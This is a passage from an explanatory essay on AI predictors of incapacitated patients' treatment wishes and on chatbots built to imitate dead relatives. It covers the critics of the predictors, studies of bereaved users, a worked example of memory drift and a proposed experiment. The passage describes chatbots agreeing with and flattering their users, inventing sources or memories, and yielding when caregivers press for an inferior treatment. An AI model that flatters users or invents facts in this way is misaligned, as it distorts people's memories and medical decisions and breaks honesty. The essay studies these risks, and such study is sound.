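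Marchegiani might answer that such clues do not express Ruth's own values, because we know what they mean only from how other people with similar habits choose. That may be a good reason not to treat the prediction as Ruth's decision. The doctor can still use it as evidence, provided someone has tested how often such predictions are right.

Earp and colleagues' 2026 reply to their critics doesn't mention Marchegiani, but it addresses a similar worry raised by Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, that the model would default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and they think experiments should settle it. Starke and Jox have since helped to build the Swiss prototype. Earp and colleagues also suggest that a predictor could give reasons, such as an email in which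 the patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. This would combine prediction with Marchegiani's retrieval, provided someone looks up the email, because language models can invent sources.

Marchegiani doubts that the study by Park and colleagues supports the proposal, because they put each interview into the model's instructions instead of fine-tuning on it, and years of emails might not fit there. This is a fair criticism of using the study to defend fine-tuning. A developer could avoid the problem by using interviews, or by searching the emails and giving the model only the relevant ones. Marchegiani also quotes the study's result as though the models were right 84% of the time, but that figure was normalised too.

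### Whether the record shows the real person

Several critics doubt that people's digital records reveal what they care about. Social media users often show the version of their lives they want others to see, and fear of criticism can shape what they post. Earp and colleagues accept this and point to other sources, such as interviews and questionnaires. They add that people also present themselves selectively when they plan their care with relatives or doctors. For example, someone may stress family and religion and say little about personal freedom.

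Relatives' descriptions may be selective in two ways. Ruth may have shown her daughter only what she wanted her to see, and the daughter may then choose which parts of that to tell the doctor. An email to an old colleague could be less guarded. Earp and colleagues recommend asking people in advance which of their records a predictor may use. This would protect Ruth's privacy but also let her leave out messages that contradict the picture she wanted to give.

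In response to the philosopher Ben Schwan, Earp and colleagues agree that a predictor should identify treatments that fit the patient's deeper values, even when fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose something else. But the tests so far count how often a system predicts what people say they would choose. Whenever fear shaped Ruth's answer, a predictor that correctly discounted the fear would score lower than one that reproduced it.

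Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to question their judgment or settle their disputes. Earp and colleagues think a predictor that only matches relatives could still help patients who have nobody, or ease the burden on relatives who would otherwise feel solely responsible. They also hope that a disagreement between predictor and surrogate would prompt the surrogate to ask whose wishes they were following. If Ruth's husband expects her to accept a ventilator and the predictor predicts she would refuse it, the doctor could ask him what Ruth had said that the predictor might have missed.

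Relatives may find it hard to resist a prediction of what the patient would want. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and leave responsibility with people, but one of their reviewers warned that surrogates could still feel pressured to use it. Earp and colleagues propose small trials to measure this pressure before hospitals adopt predictors widely. Such trials should also record whether the predictor learned from the same relatives, because its agreement with them would then add little evidence of the patient's wishes.

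### Making a chatbot from memories

Relatives have more control over a chatbot that imitates a dead person, and most do not build one to find out what the person would have chosen. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 bereaved people aged 22 to 50. Each described the personality and way of speaking of a dead relative or friend. A researcher gave the description to GPT-4, lightly edited its replies and passed them to the participant through a chat window. Participants spent about 20 minutes with a version that spoke as the dead person and another 20 with one that spoke about that person.

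Users cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was factually correct. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the man could not get back into the conversation. A woman recognised her grandmother in the version that spoke about her, because her grandmother had also tended to talk at people instead of with them. This match was accidental, since GPT-4 had no information about the habit.

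A chatbot can therefore seem authentic without representing the person's values correctly. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, separates being like a particular person from being like a human in general, and proposes to measure resemblance by how well a judge can tell the original from the copy:

resemblance = 1 − |2 × share of correct guesses − 1|

If Ruth's husband could tell her real messages from a chatbot's 75% of the time, the resemblance score would be 0.5. If he could do no better than chance, it would be 1. But a perfect score on messages about dinner or the weather would be little evidence that the chatbot's answer about ventilators was right, because there would be no real message from Ruth to compare it with.

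Three of Manning and colleagues' participants were poor judges for another reason. They had been children when the person died, at least 20 years earlier. They could tell whether a reply fitted their idea of that person, but they had probably never known the person's adult concerns well.

Participants treated the chatbot as the dead person even when it explicitly spoke about that person rather than as them. One man used this version to ask his grandfather for advice, and when it described what his grandfather would have told him, he replied, "That sounds like him." The researchers had given GPT-4 only a short description, so much of the advice must have come from the model's general training. If a learner later asked this man what his grandfather believed, his answer might include some of that advice.

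In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) studied the process over a longer period by interviewing 26 people in China who had used chatbots of the dead for one month to two years, mostly to talk to a parent or grandparent. Users chose what to tell the chatbot. One woman described her grandmother's warmth, illnesses and some regrets, but left out matters she considered a family shame. A second user wrote a timeline of her relationship with her boyfriend, and a third supplied a friend's favourite phrases.

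When a reply seemed wrong, users often corrected it. One woman told the chatbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Others made excuses for it, including a man who blamed its memory lapses on his uncle's age. Correction can remove real errors. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a chatbot that a user had modelled on a dead relative at first gave stereotypical elder's advice about going to bed early and eating particular foods. But users can only correct a chatbot towards the person they remember, or would like to remember.

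Li and Lan report that users tended to play down a dead person's faults and strengthen their good qualities. The woman who corrected her father's chatbot said she would gradually forget his stubborn and stern side because she did not want him to be like that. Another woman showed her grandmother's chatbot an old photograph, and it replied with a story about a windy day and a scarf. She began to wonder, "did something like this really happen?", and could not tell whether she had forgotten the day or the chatbot had invented it.

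These are individual cases. Li and Lan don't count how many users had similar experiences or check the users' memories against records. They recruited people from social media groups about digital mourning, who may have been unusually open to the technology. Many users also found comfort. One felt guilty for having thought that death might end her grandmother's suffering. She talked about this with a chatbot imitating her grandmother and felt forgiven. That may be a good reason to use a chatbot, but the forgiveness is not evidence about her grandmother.

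### How the informant and the chatbot influence each other

Suppose Ruth dies and her husband makes a chatbot of her. He describes her as a fighter who loved weekends with her relatives, and does not mention that she often visited them to please him. He talks to the chatbot most evenings. It repeats what he told it, and he corrects whatever sounds unlike her. In time he remembers Ruth partly through these conversations, and he draws on those memories when he adds new details.

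When Ruth's husband corrects the chatbot that imitates her, he can remove things that are true. If it replies that she would rather have stayed at home, he will reject the reply because he never knew this about her. He will accept a false story about a happy family lunch because it fits his picture of her. Every correction brings the chatbot closer to that picture, including the parts that are wrong, so he will think it is becoming more accurate.

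Experiments on memory suggest how the chatbot might then change the husband. People come to believe descriptions they have adjusted for an audience, and when they repeat some memories, related ones become harder to recall. He can talk to the chatbot at any time, and most of its information about Ruth comes from him. Its tendency to agree with him could make these effects worse. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) examines a related problem in medical advice, using simulated caregivers who press a model to accept an inferior treatment, for example by tying it to their beliefs about responsible care.

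A small calculation shows how the errors could build up. Suppose Ruth's enjoyment of those weekends was 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and her husband remembers this correctly. Each month he tells the chatbot that her enjoyment was 1 point higher than he remembers, the chatbot repeats this, and his memory moves a fifth of the way towards what he reads.

| Month | What he remembers at the start | What he tells the chatbot | What he remembers afterwards |
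|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

After ten months he sincerely remembers an 8, although he never exaggerated by more than 1 point at a time. Suppose that each month he also reads Ruth's diaries, which show a 6, and his memory moves a fifth of the distance back towards them. The drift then stops at 7, where the two influences balance. Nobody has measured how strongly chatbots change real memories, so the speed here is invented. The example still shows why a source that neither the husband nor the chatbot can alter would be useful.

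A judge who later decides about Ruth's house might hear from the husband and also read the chatbot's answers. The judge should count them as one witness, because all of the chatbot's information about Ruth came from him. The judge would do better to ask for the husband's first description, from before he used the chatbot, and the list of his corrections. If he repeatedly corrected replies in which Ruth wanted to be alone, the judge would at least know which subject to ask other people about.

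### An experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have given a model only relatives' descriptions of a living person and then checked its predictions against that person's own answers. Researchers could do this with existing methods. They might recruit 400 adults, along with each adult's partner, another relative and a friend. The adults would answer questions about their values and choose between treatments in 20 scenarios, then repeat both tasks two weeks later to measure their consistency. Each partner, relative and friend would separately describe the person in an interview, predict the person's answers and give their own.

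The researchers would then have the same model predict each person's answers several times, with different information:

| What the model receives | What this would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and other basic facts | How well it does without knowing the person |
| A description of someone else of the same age and sex | Whether any personal description changes its accuracy |
| One informant's description | What the informant's knowledge adds |
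| All three informants' descriptions | Whether informants correct one another |
| An interview with the person | How much is lost by relying on others |

Suppose a model's predictions about a woman are right 66% of the time when it has basic facts about her, 66% when it has a stranger's description of her, and 70% when it has her daughter's description. Suppose also that the daughter's own predictions are right 68% of the time. Her description would then contain information about her mother, and the model would have used it slightly better than she did. If the model also scored 70% with the stranger's description, the improvement would not depend on what the daughter knew.

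As in tests of relatives, the researchers should look separately at the adults who disagreed with the majority. They should also compare the model's errors with the informants' own wishes. If the model wrongly predicted acceptance mainly when the informant would have accepted, the informants would have projected their own wishes into their descriptions and so misled the model.

The same families could help measure how chatbots affect memory. With the adults' consent, half the informants, chosen at random, would spend a month talking to a chatbot built from their own description, and the other half would spend the same time writing about the person. Both groups would then describe the person again. If the chatbot users' descriptions had moved further from the person's own answers, the researchers could calculate how far and in which direction.

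Informants whose partner or friend is alive can keep checking their memories against that person, so studying them might underestimate what happens after a death. Some people in hospice care might agree to record their answers while they still can, and their relatives could describe them then and again a year after the death. Researchers could compare relatives who had used a chatbot with relatives who had not, but they would have to allow for differences between people who choose to use one and people who don't.
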